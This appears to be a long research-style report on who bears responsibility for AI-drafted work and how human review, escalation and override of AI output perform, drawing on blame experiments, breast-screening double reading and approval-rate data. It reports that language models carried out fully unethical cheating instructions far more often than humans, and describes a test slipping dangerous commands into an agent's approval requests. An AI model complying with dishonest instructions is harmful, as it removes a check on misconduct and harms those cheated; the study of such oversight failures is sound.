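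Sanctions don't work on an AI agent, although some firms copy their outward form. A logistics executive told Wiles and colleagues about an AI agent with a job description and performance targets, "just like anyone else". Their imaginary accounts-payable agent, Heath Ledger, receives monthly performance reviews. A bad review might lose Alex a promotion, but it has no consequences for Heath Ledger. Kun holds that accountability requires a sanction, so somebody has to find a responsible party behind the AI, such as its developer, and hold that party to account. Regulators may be able to do this, but a finance manager usually can't do much to a software vendor beyond complaining.

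Alex also has a reputation to protect, which is a reason to recheck the draft before the manager sees it. Any error Alex corrects is one fewer for the manager to find. Wiles and colleagues' experiment could not measure this benefit, because every group received the same documents with the same planted errors. At work, a manager might reasonably expect Alex's draft to have fewer errors in the places where they would be most embarrassing, but not expect the same of ALEX-3.

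An AI system may not learn from a correction as a subordinate would. If the manager tells Alex that the headcount was a year out of date, Alex will probably check the staff list next time. The same comment typed to an AI system may have no effect on next year's budget unless the system stores it or somebody changes the instructions. But once somebody fixes the problem, the fix can reach every department that uses the system, whereas correcting Alex improves only Alex's work. The manager therefore has to report errors to whoever maintains the AI as well as correct the draft.

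A subordinate can also refuse an instruction. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed human or machine agents in tasks where cheating paid. People did not always ask large language models for more cheating than they asked of humans, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions tailored to the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. If a manager asks for a budget that hides an overspend, a subordinate may object, but an AI may simply write it, so the manager loses a check on their own conduct.

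### Too little blame or too much

Philosophers and social scientists have drawn opposite conclusions about who takes the blame when a machine goes wrong. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that perhaps nobody can. We normally hold a machine's operator responsible for what it does. But the operator of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict its behavior, and Matthias argues that we can't fairly hold people responsible for what they could not predict. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument, the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

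The argument is weaker for a reviewer than for an operator. The finance manager cannot predict that ALEX-3 will copy last year's headcount, but doesn't need to, because comparing the draft with the current staff list will reveal the error. A manager who skips that check is responsible for skipping it, whether or not they are also responsible for the error. This assumes that the manager has the staff list and enough time to use it. A manager with 20 minutes to review five long budgets is in a position much closer to that of Matthias's operator.

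*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite problem, in which people do find somebody to blame but choose the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. An *Observer* column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the control-room operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and the media coverage of them. Those cases show that people can take the blame for systems they barely control, but not how often this happens.

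The accountability wedge, the gap between the blame a manager feels and the blame that can be enforced, connects the responsibility gap to the crumple zone. A manager may check ALEX-3's draft as if no one would be responsible for its errors, then take the blame when one costs the company money.

If people put some of the blame on an AI and then learn that it cannot bear any, they have to reassign that share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.

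About 36% of the jurors had assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Three of them began with identical answers to a case about a leaked manuscript, with 15% of the fault on the AI, and then went different ways:

| Share of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, juror 1 | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
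| Second answer, juror 2 | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, juror 3 | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror 1 gave all of the AI's fault to its deployer. Juror 2 kept the three remaining shares in proportion. Juror 3 reduced the deployer's share and moved fault to the user and the victim. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its fault went to the user or the victim. That figure includes jurors who kept the proportions, like juror 2. Only 27% gave the user or the victim more than a proportional share.

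The AI's user is the closest counterpart to the reviewing manager. After jurors learned about the AI's legal status, users gained fault in about half of the answers that had blamed the AI, but gained more than their proportional share in only about one in six. This is modest support for the crumple zone, and it may overstate the effect, because some jurors probably changed their minds at random and the study had no group that answered twice without that information.

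With human employees, by contrast, American law gives an employer who is liable for an employee's conduct the employee's whole share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the 60% threshold at which it could have to pay all the damages. If the same rule applied to AI, the deployer would always take on the AI's share. Few of the jurors applied that rule to AI on their own, and a manager cannot count on a company's leaders to apply it either.

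### People take more responsibility when their partner is an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake if the other member is an AI. In four experiments with 1,801 participants in total, people read about a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story doesn't indicate which member caused it. Participants then divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

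In some versions, the participants imagined themselves as the employee, and in others they judged somebody else. The table shows the average share of responsibility they gave to that employee:

| Experiment and mistake | Who the employee is | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: falsified client data | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
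| 2: wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4: discrimination | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4: discrimination | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

All six differences are statistically significant and in the same direction, and the severity of the mistake made little difference. Participants took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, but not always most of it. In the first experiment, they still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. They also disagreed more about how to share responsibility than participants with a human partner did (a standard deviation of 33 points against 24).

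Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy. People see an AI as something that works within limits set by others, which leaves the human as the one who could have acted differently. To test this, the second experiment also asked how autonomous the two partners were relative to each other. The human's score was about 18 points higher with an AI partner than with a human one. Each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 more points of responsibility, after accounting for the type of partner. This splits the total effect of having an AI partner into a part that runs through autonomy and a remainder:

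$$12.15 \approx 17.62 \times 0.30 + 6.82$$

Autonomy accounts for about 5.3 of the 12 points, or 44%, but the calculation does not establish that autonomy caused the shift. The researchers randomised the type of partner but not its autonomy, which participants rated on a similar scale after they had assigned responsibility. Someone who has just blamed the employee may rate the employee as more autonomous to be consistent. A firmer test would be to tell some participants that the AI is tightly restricted and others that the same AI is free to decide.

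Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI partner did not significantly increase participants' feeling that their worth was threatened, a feeling that might lead people to accept responsibility. Participants credited the AI with less of a mind than a human colleague, which might lead people to excuse it, but these ratings did not predict how they assigned responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found at most a weak link between blaming an AI system and thinking that everyday AI systems can plan or feel.

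The human in these experiments takes extra blame for no good reason, as in a moral crumple zone, but has more control than Elish's operators, who had very little. The bank employee had as much say in the loans as the partner did, and participants seem to have blamed the employee partly because they considered the employee free to act. The experiments therefore don't prove the moral crumple zone, and they don't show whether people would still blame an employee who could not have overruled the AI.

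### Why did some managers take less?

The managers in Wiles and colleagues' study seem to have done the opposite. In firms with AI on the organisational chart, they assigned themselves about nine points less accountability when the draft came from an AI employee than when it came from an AI tool. However, Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human, so the matching comparison is between the AI, ALEX-3, and the human, Alex.

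Across all firms, that comparison shows almost no conflict. Managers kept about 59 of the 100 points for themselves with the tool, 57 with ALEX-3 and 56 with Alex. Perceived autonomy would predict this order if people see a tool as the least autonomous author and a human as the most, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence. The division of the remaining points changed more. Managers assigned about 17 points to the AI system with ALEX-3. With Alex, they assigned none to an AI system and about 15 more to the team. Since the survey had no separate option for Alex, managers presumably counted Alex as part of the team. On average, then, they assigned about as many points to the AI as they would have assigned to a human author.

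The conflict is real only in firms with AI on the chart. There, the estimates show a nine-point drop with ALEX-3 and a rise of about six points with Alex, both compared with the tool. Autonomy could explain this only if managers saw ALEX-3 as more autonomous than a human employee, which is hard to believe. But these estimates have the weaknesses described earlier, including small groups and the pooling problem. The evidence that people take more responsibility alongside an AI is much stronger, though it comes from imaginary loan decisions.

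People generally go easier on themselves than on others, but the fourth experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues is evidence that this isn't why the managers took less responsibility. Participants assigned themselves about nine points less responsibility than they assigned somebody else, with either kind of partner. An AI partner raised the human's share by 10.3 points when participants judged themselves and by 9.0 when they judged somebody else, a difference well within the range of chance.

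Roles are a more promising explanation. The bank employee and the AI were partners, so without other information an even split was the natural starting point. The finance managers supervised the author and had to approve the result, whoever wrote it. Supervisors answer for subordinates of any kind, which could explain why the managers' own share hardly changed between Alex and ALEX-3 across all firms.

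Some evidence suggests that an agent's role can matter more than whether it is human. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second decided on its own to hack banks. Participants put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether human or AI. By the same logic, people may blame the person who wrote a budget more than the person who approved it. Calling the AI an employee makes it sound more like the budget's author, while calling it a tool leaves the manager as the author. This fits the direction of the managers' answers, but it doesn't explain why the effect appears only in firms with AI on the chart. Neither set of experiments compared an AI partner with an AI subordinate, so the role explanation remains a guess.

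The two groups also answered different questions. The bank's investigators had already confirmed a mistake, and participants had to give the human any points of responsibility they didn't give the AI. The managers were dividing accountability for documents without having been told how many errors they contained, and they could also give points to their team or the company's leaders. A manager who assigns 27 points to ALEX-3 might answer differently after the budget has caused a loss.

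### Asking an AI to cheat

Using an AI does not seem to protect people from blame when they ask for misconduct. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues tested whether observers report misconduct as readily when the agent is an AI as when it is a human (*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, 2026). In the first part of the study, 600 people instructed either a human or an AI agent to report the results of die rolls. They could tell the agent how strongly to favor profit over accuracy, and false reports took money from a charity. Delegating to an AI did more damage, because people made more unethical requests of AI agents, which were also more likely to comply. Zoe Rahwan, who worked on the earlier cheating experiments, attributes such requests to a "convenient moral distance between people and their actions" (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Delegation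 to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*).

Another 300 people then saw the instructions and could pay to report them. A report took the gain from the person who had given the instruction and sent it to the charity. The more unethical the request, the more likely observers were to report it, but it made no difference whether the request had gone to a human or an AI.

Observers still reported AI delegation more often overall, because more of the requests were bad. To use invented numbers, if observers report 20% of mild requests and 60% of serious ones, they will report 30% of all requests to humans when a quarter of those are serious. They will report 40% of all requests to AI when half are serious, even though they apply the same standard. In the experiment, the additional reports cancelled out the extra harm to the charity.

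This setting favoured whistleblowers. Each report automatically took away the wrongdoer's gain, whereas a real company would first have to believe the report and act on it. The observers could also read the instruction. In an office, a human subordinate who receives a dishonest request witnesses it, but an instruction to an AI may sit in a chat history that nobody else opens. A manager who skims ALEX-3's budget and signs it has given no dishonest instruction for an observer to report.

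## Does a second review make up for a weaker first one?

A colleague who reviews a budget after the manager may find errors that the manager missed. A manager who checks poorly but escalates often could therefore still produce a budget as accurate as a careful reviewer's. This works only if the colleague notices different errors from the manager and has enough time to look for them.

### Two reviewers on paper

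Let *r*₁ be the first reviewer's recall and *e* the share of documents that the first reviewer escalates. If the second reviewer catches a share *r*₂ of the errors still left in those documents, the two together catch

$$R = r_1 + e\,(1-r_1)\,r_2$$

The table applies this to the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment whose firms list AI on an organisational chart:

| Named author | First reviewer's recall | Escalation rate | Total caught if *r*₂ = 0.37 | Total caught if *r*₂ = 0.25 |
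|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.37 | 50% | 49% | 45% |
| AI employee | 0.30 | 72% | 49% | 43% |

With an *r*₂ of 0.37, the recall of managers reviewing the tool's drafts, the extra escalation almost exactly makes up for the weaker first review. The company pays for 22 more second reviews per 100 documents and ends up with about the same number of errors. The regression coefficients imply more moderate estimates, a first-review recall of 0.32 and an escalation rate of 68%, which also give a total recall of about 49%.

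The value of *r*₂ is an assumption, because the experiment recorded requests for a second review but not what a second reviewer would have found. A colleague at the same firm would probably also hear that ALEX-3 wrote the budget. If that lowered the colleague's recall to 0.30 as well, the total for the AI employee would be 45%.

The formula also assumes that escalation doesn't depend on the quality of the first review. Suppose half of the managers catch 20% of the errors and the other half catch 54%, which averages 37%. If *r*₂ is 0.37, escalating only the weaker half's budgets raises the share of errors caught to 52%, while escalating only the stronger half's raises it to 46% with the same number of second reviews.

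*r*₂ can be lower than *r*₁ even when both reviewers are equally skilled, because the errors the first one misses tend to be harder to catch. Suppose half the errors are obvious and any reviewer catches 64% of them, while the other half are subtle and any reviewer catches 10%. Each reviewer working alone has a recall of 0.37. The first reviewer leaves behind 36% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones, and a second reviewer of the same ability catches only 25% of these. A careless first reviewer would leave more obvious errors for the second to find, so the true gap between the two groups might be smaller than the last column suggests.

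### Two people watching a machine

Early research on crews suggested that a second person might not help at all. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared individuals with two-person crews on a simulated flight. Skitka's NASA report on the work, *Automation*, describes 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, which the other instruments contradicted.

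Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than individuals. If two people each missed 1.85 of the six events on average, and their misses were independent, only about 0.6 of the six events should be missed by both.

The crews differed somewhat from a manager and a second reviewer, though. Only the pilot could respond to events, and the co-pilot had to work through 75 multiplication problems while monitoring the screen. A colleague reviewing an escalated budget can give it undivided attention, at least for a while.

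Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested a sequence closer to escalation. They analysed data from 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that they believed a robot had already inspected. The robot made no errors for the first three quarters of the session, then missed five defects. People working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five, while people working alone found 4.23.

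The two groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same amount of it. The people who inspected boards after the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. Psychologists call reduced effort in shared work social loafing, but a supervisor could not have detected it here by timing the inspections.

Even so, the robot and a person together found far more defects than a person alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and people found an average of 3.3 more, for a total of about 98%, assuming they left the robot's correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80%. Because of loafing, the pair missed roughly one more defect out of the 96, which is a small loss unless that defect is dangerous.

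A second reviewer may loaf less when the first reviewer is weaker. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people checked a document after somebody else. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if that checker had been less reliable. A manager who escalates a budget with the message "I only had time to skim this" might therefore get a better second review than one who presents it as finished.

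### Seeing the first reviewer's decision

Suppose the manager flags ten entries in a budget and sends it to the financial controller. The controller may check only the ten flags and treat everything else as already approved. If the manager overlooked a duplicated licence, the controller will then overlook it too, even though either of them might have spotted it in a fresh copy. This overlap in their errors lowers *r*₂. Radiologists call it an alliterative error when one reader repeats another's mistake.

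Cymek tested both arrangements with people searching simulated mammograms for a hidden letter. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%, slightly more than the roughly 64% expected if two people searched independently at the solo rate.

In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner, who then missed every target in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors did (7.0 seconds against 8.9). But in that last quarter, pairs found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for people working alone. The marks came from a script, so the experiment could not show whether a real partner's particular mistakes would spread. Participants also had no other tasks. In an earlier study that Cymek cites, people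 who did have other tasks checked considerably less when they came second.

Breast screening provides much larger samples, because two readers often examine the same mammogram. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021). For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. If the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a group made the decision, which is called arbitration.

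The second readers followed alarms but not approvals. If the first reader wanted to call a woman back for tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader saw no problem, the second called the woman back about 2.3% of the time in either case. (These estimates are for women at their first screening.)

Letting the second reader see the first decision did not noticeably reduce the number of extra cancers found, either. Second reading and arbitration raised the number of cancers found by about 9% over the first reader's total when the first decision was hidden and 10% when it was visible. The centres mostly chose their own policies, so other differences between them may have affected the results. But Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of a programme without arbitration, where screening caught 83% of cancers when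 the second reader could not see the first decision and 76% when they could.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, put an AI in the first reader's place. Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women after seeing marks from either the AI or another radiologist. Across 1,760 readings, each of one breast, the outcomes for the second readers were:

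| First reader's result | Number | What the second reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20 |
| Found a cancer | 316 | Wrongly dismissed 13 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Corrected 193 |
| Correctly saw no cancer | 998 | Raised 55 new false alarms |

The second reading raised the share of cancers found only from 86% to 88%. If second readers had found 86% of the missed cancers and dismissed none of the correct marks, the total would have been about 98%. Some of that shortfall may come from seeing the first reader's marks, but a cancer that one expert misses is also likely to be hard for the next to find. Second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks, which the formula leaves out because it assumes a second reviewer never undoes a correct flag.

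These radiologists did not become more deferential when they knew an AI had done the first reading. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that they overturned it were about twice as high if it came from the AI than if it came from a human, mainly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. They also corrected more errors when told whether the first reader was a human or an AI. The teachers in Greece, by contrast, accepted more of a harsh mark when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The radiologists had seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures beforehand, which may have helped.

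### Different eyes, and someone to judge between them

A second reviewer who tends to make different mistakes from the first should be more valuable than one who makes the same mistakes less often. AI and human reviewers may complement each other in this way. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT to review 179 software changes that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions but raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful.

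With so little overlap, a second reviewer could add a lot, but someone has to read and reject the other 60% of the new issues. The researchers left experiments on joint human and AI review for future work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that a person decide, based on how critical or complex a change is, whether a human should review it as well as the AI. This is a sensible design for escalation, but the proposal doesn't show what the human would catch.

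The best evidence on this problem again comes from breast screening. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took past mammograms from 45,602 women and replaced the second human reader with an AI. Pairs drawn from 22 professional readers then arbitrated the cases that needed it. After arbitration, the human and AI together caught 49.2% of cancers and two humans caught 48.0%. (Both figures are low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.)

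Arbitration removed much of what the AI had added. When the second reader was an AI, at least one reader flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but arbitration reduced that to 9%. When both readers were human, the share fell from 15% to 6%. In all, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who turned out to have cancer.

Some of those decisions were reasonable. For 84 of the 93 women, the researchers could compare the AI's marks with the location of the cancer, and in 36 of those cases the AI had not marked the cancer correctly. An arbitrator who sees healthy tissue at the marked spot has good reason to dismiss the alarm. The finance equivalent would be a reviewer who correctly senses that a budget is wrong but points to the wrong line.

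### Who does the extra reviews?

As managers escalate more, the delay can grow much faster than the number of requests. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalations as a queue. With one second reviewer, random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu\,(\mu-\lambda)}$$

where *λ* is the number of escalations per week and *μ* is the number the reviewer can handle. Suppose a company produces 100 budgets a week and its controller can review 80 in 40 working hours. If managers escalate 50, each waits an average of 50 minutes. If they escalate 72, the wait is 4.5 hours. At 80 or more, the backlog grows without limit. *SARC* counts an escalation as ineffective if the wait is longer than the period in which someone can still reverse the action.

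*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) separates the cost of reviewing an escalated case from the cost of congestion, which rises as the queue lengthens. A manager who escalates a case may have to wait for an answer, but everyone further back in the queue waits longer too, and the manager has little reason to take their delay into account.

Congestion can also make the second review worse. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, every minute spent checking one output delays the tasks behind it, so reviewers with a long queue check fewer of the AI's outputs. Suppose the controller has time for only 50 careful reviews but spreads that time over 72 budgets. If recall falls in proportion to the time per budget, *r*₂ drops from 0.37 to about 0.26, with no change in the controller's skill or effort. The total caught in ALEX-3's drafts is then about 43%, while the total for the tool's drafts, with 50 escalations,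 stays at 49%, so the extra escalations no longer make up for the weaker first review.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if the load grows at a compound rate and review capacity grows only linearly, the load eventually exceeds capacity. If the load grows 5% a month, doubling capacity once delays that point by about 14 months. Halving the growth rate instead would double the time left before the queue overflows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

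In Warren and colleagues' study, using an AI as the second reader halved ordinary readings but raised arbitrations by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) similarly reports 46% fewer screening readings and 60% more arbitration readings.

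Saving time overall can still leave some people with more work. In some screening services, radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration, so saving their time does not give arbitrators more time. The UK already has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to Warren and colleagues.

The extra reviews are more useful if they go to the right cases. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI sent 1,345 additional cases to senior readers. The readers called back 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, which is one cancer for every 122 extra reviews. In a simulation, a stricter threshold would have sent 896 cases and found 10 of the 11 cancers, so the other 449 reviews added only one. These cases came from an AI rather than an uncertain reviewer, but they took up senior readers' time in the same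 way. About 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading.

A randomised trial in Sweden, MASAI, used an AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that 105,934 women took part. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group with standard double reading. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with the same rate of false alarms, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The AI also helped the radiologists read the images, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from giving the riskiest cases a second review.

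## How do review and intervention change in working organisations?

Breast-screening services decide in advance who reads each image and when a second person reads it. Most people who work with AI have no such rules. They decide as they work when to edit, approve, interrupt or take over, and they can intervene too little, too much or too late. A company needs to know which of these problems it has, because telling everyone to intervene more would harm the work of people who already intervene too much.

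### Fewer edits to an AI partner's text

In the main experiment of *Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2,234 people in the United States made advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each shared an online workspace with another person or an AI agent, and both kinds of partner could chat, write text and choose images. People with AI partners delegated 17% more work and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text than people with human partners. They also produced 50% more ads each, so they made far fewer edits per ad.

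Weaker review is one possible explanation for this, but there are at least two others. The AI's text may have needed less editing, since independent raters preferred the text from teams that included an AI. People may also have corrected the text by instructing the AI instead of editing it themselves. They sent 62% more messages when their partner was an AI, and in particular wrote more suggestions and instructions. For example, a finance manager can correct the headcount in a budget by telling the AI to use this month's staff list, without editing the budget directly.

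The researchers didn't plant errors in the ads, so the experiment can't show how many the participants missed. When the researchers ran the ads on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team did about equally well overall. If less editing did any harm, better text or some other advantage made up for it.

The results for images are less reassuring. Teams of two people made better images, and people who delegated more to an AI produced better text but no better images. Some may have delegated tasks that the AI did no better than they would have. But participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated a lot may have differed from the others in skill or interest.

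The ads made with AI also resembled one another more. A reviewer who looks at one ad at a time cannot notice this.

### Approving dangerous commands

Claude Code provides more direct evidence that people check too little. This AI agent from Anthropic edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and until August 2026 users had to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these approval requests.

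A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are safe and someone who read each one carefully might approve even more than 97%. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

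Testers refused about 17% of requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit probably explains some of this fall. But people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the testers who got that far may have been less careful from the start.

If the 3% of requests that ordinary users refuse are all false alarms, the testers' hit rate of 13.6% implies a signal detection sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.8 and a criterion (*c*) of about 1.5. By these measures, the testers were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and also needed a lot of evidence before they would refuse. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different people.

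The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. Programmers working on their own projects have more reason to read a command before approving it. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing these approvals with an automated check.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, although the same group approves nearly every command. Many of those who rejected a plan probably just preferred another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well users find errors. Unlike a command, a plan arrives before the work starts and describes the whole job.

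### Making good work worse

Too much intervention is harder to recognise, because changing a draft looks like diligence. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work either without AI or with one of thirteen language models. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. For tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali also collected answers from the models working alone.

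| Who did the task | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with a model | 4.3 |

Ten times more training compute raised a model's own grade by about half a point. The grades of people who used the model stayed near 4.35, with no detectable difference. Merali concludes that people improved the work of weaker models and worsened the work of stronger ones.

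However, the grades don't show that anyone spoiled a good draft. Participants did the task themselves, using the chatbot as much or as little as they liked, rather than approving a finished report. Someone who asked a strong model only to tidy up a paragraph never received a grade-6 report that they could make worse. A better test would compare what the model wrote in each conversation with what the person submitted. This may be possible, because the website Merali built for the experiment monitored how people used the models.

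The groups were also small, averaging fewer than 40, because just over 500 people were divided among thirteen models and a control group. The comparison of grades used only some of the tasks. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit from stronger models.

Even so, many people clearly failed to get the best out of a strong model. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, and the average grade was 4.35, so many missed the bonus. Either they could not tell that the model's answer was better than their own, or they did not think a better answer was worth the effort. The first possibility is the worrying one for review, because a finance manager who can't recognise a better forecast may wrongly change it back to last year's method.

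*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) measured more directly how experts use an AI's opinion. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients, with or without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. It improved accuracy when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

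The researchers found two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's opinion with their own. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had already seen. A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how the mistakes interact:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{own odds} \times \Lambda^{w}$$

Here Λ is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if not, and *w* is the weight the radiologist gives it. The correct weight is 1.

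Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction has a Λ of 6. A radiologist who gives the prediction full weight raises the chance to 60%. One who gives it half weight raises the chance only to 38%, which is in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues show that if underweighting is the only mistake, seeing the AI's predictions always improves diagnosis.

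But the radiologist and the AI have used the same X-ray. If both predictions rest on the same shadow, the AI's adds little to what the radiologist already knew. The correct Λ might then be only 1.2, which should raise the chance of disease from 20% to 23%. A radiologist who uses a Λ of 6 and a weight of one half ends up at 38%, which is further from 23% than the original estimate was. So a person can give an AI's prediction too little weight and still change their estimate too much in response to it.

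Overruling the AI is therefore not the only source of harm in this experiment. Telling radiologists to trust it more would fix the underweighting, but in the example it would push the estimate even further above 23%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most patients would do best with a diagnosis from either the radiologist or the AI alone. A diagnosis is "correct" here if it agrees with the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists. The algorithm dates from 2019.

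Radiologists' diagnoses improved when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Similarly, a finance manager may add most to a draft by supplying information the drafter could not know, such as a plan to close a department next month.

### Taking over too late

An experiment in customer service shows what can happen when a person steps in only after an AI has run into trouble. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the 17-day experiment, which took place in August 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. The company randomly chose 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled simple chats, while they handled the rest themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent.

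For the simple chats, the agent reduced the average duration but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. To find out why, Wang and colleagues divided the agent's 11,069 chats by what happened in them. Monitoring software handed some of them over to the worker, either because the agent couldn't solve the problem or because the customer seemed upset. Workers could also take over without waiting for the software. (The paper calls all of these escalations.)

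| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-over for a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hand-over because the customer was upset | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

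The changes are relative to similar chats that a person handled from start to finish. The durations differ from the published ones because the paper presents the regression's logarithmic coefficients as percentages, while the table converts them to percentage changes. The evidence that repeat contact fell after unprompted takeovers is weak, since the result is significant only at the 10% level.

Hand-overs for upset customers came late in the chat, after frustration had built up. Workers then seem to have made less effort. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical hand-over, and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw these chats as beyond saving.

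Workers' pay gave them little reason to try. Alibaba paid for these simple chats by number alone, while pay for other chats also depended on quality, so an upset customer meant more work for the same money. This is a workplace example of the incentive problem in the earlier models, although nobody varied the pay to test whether it mattered.

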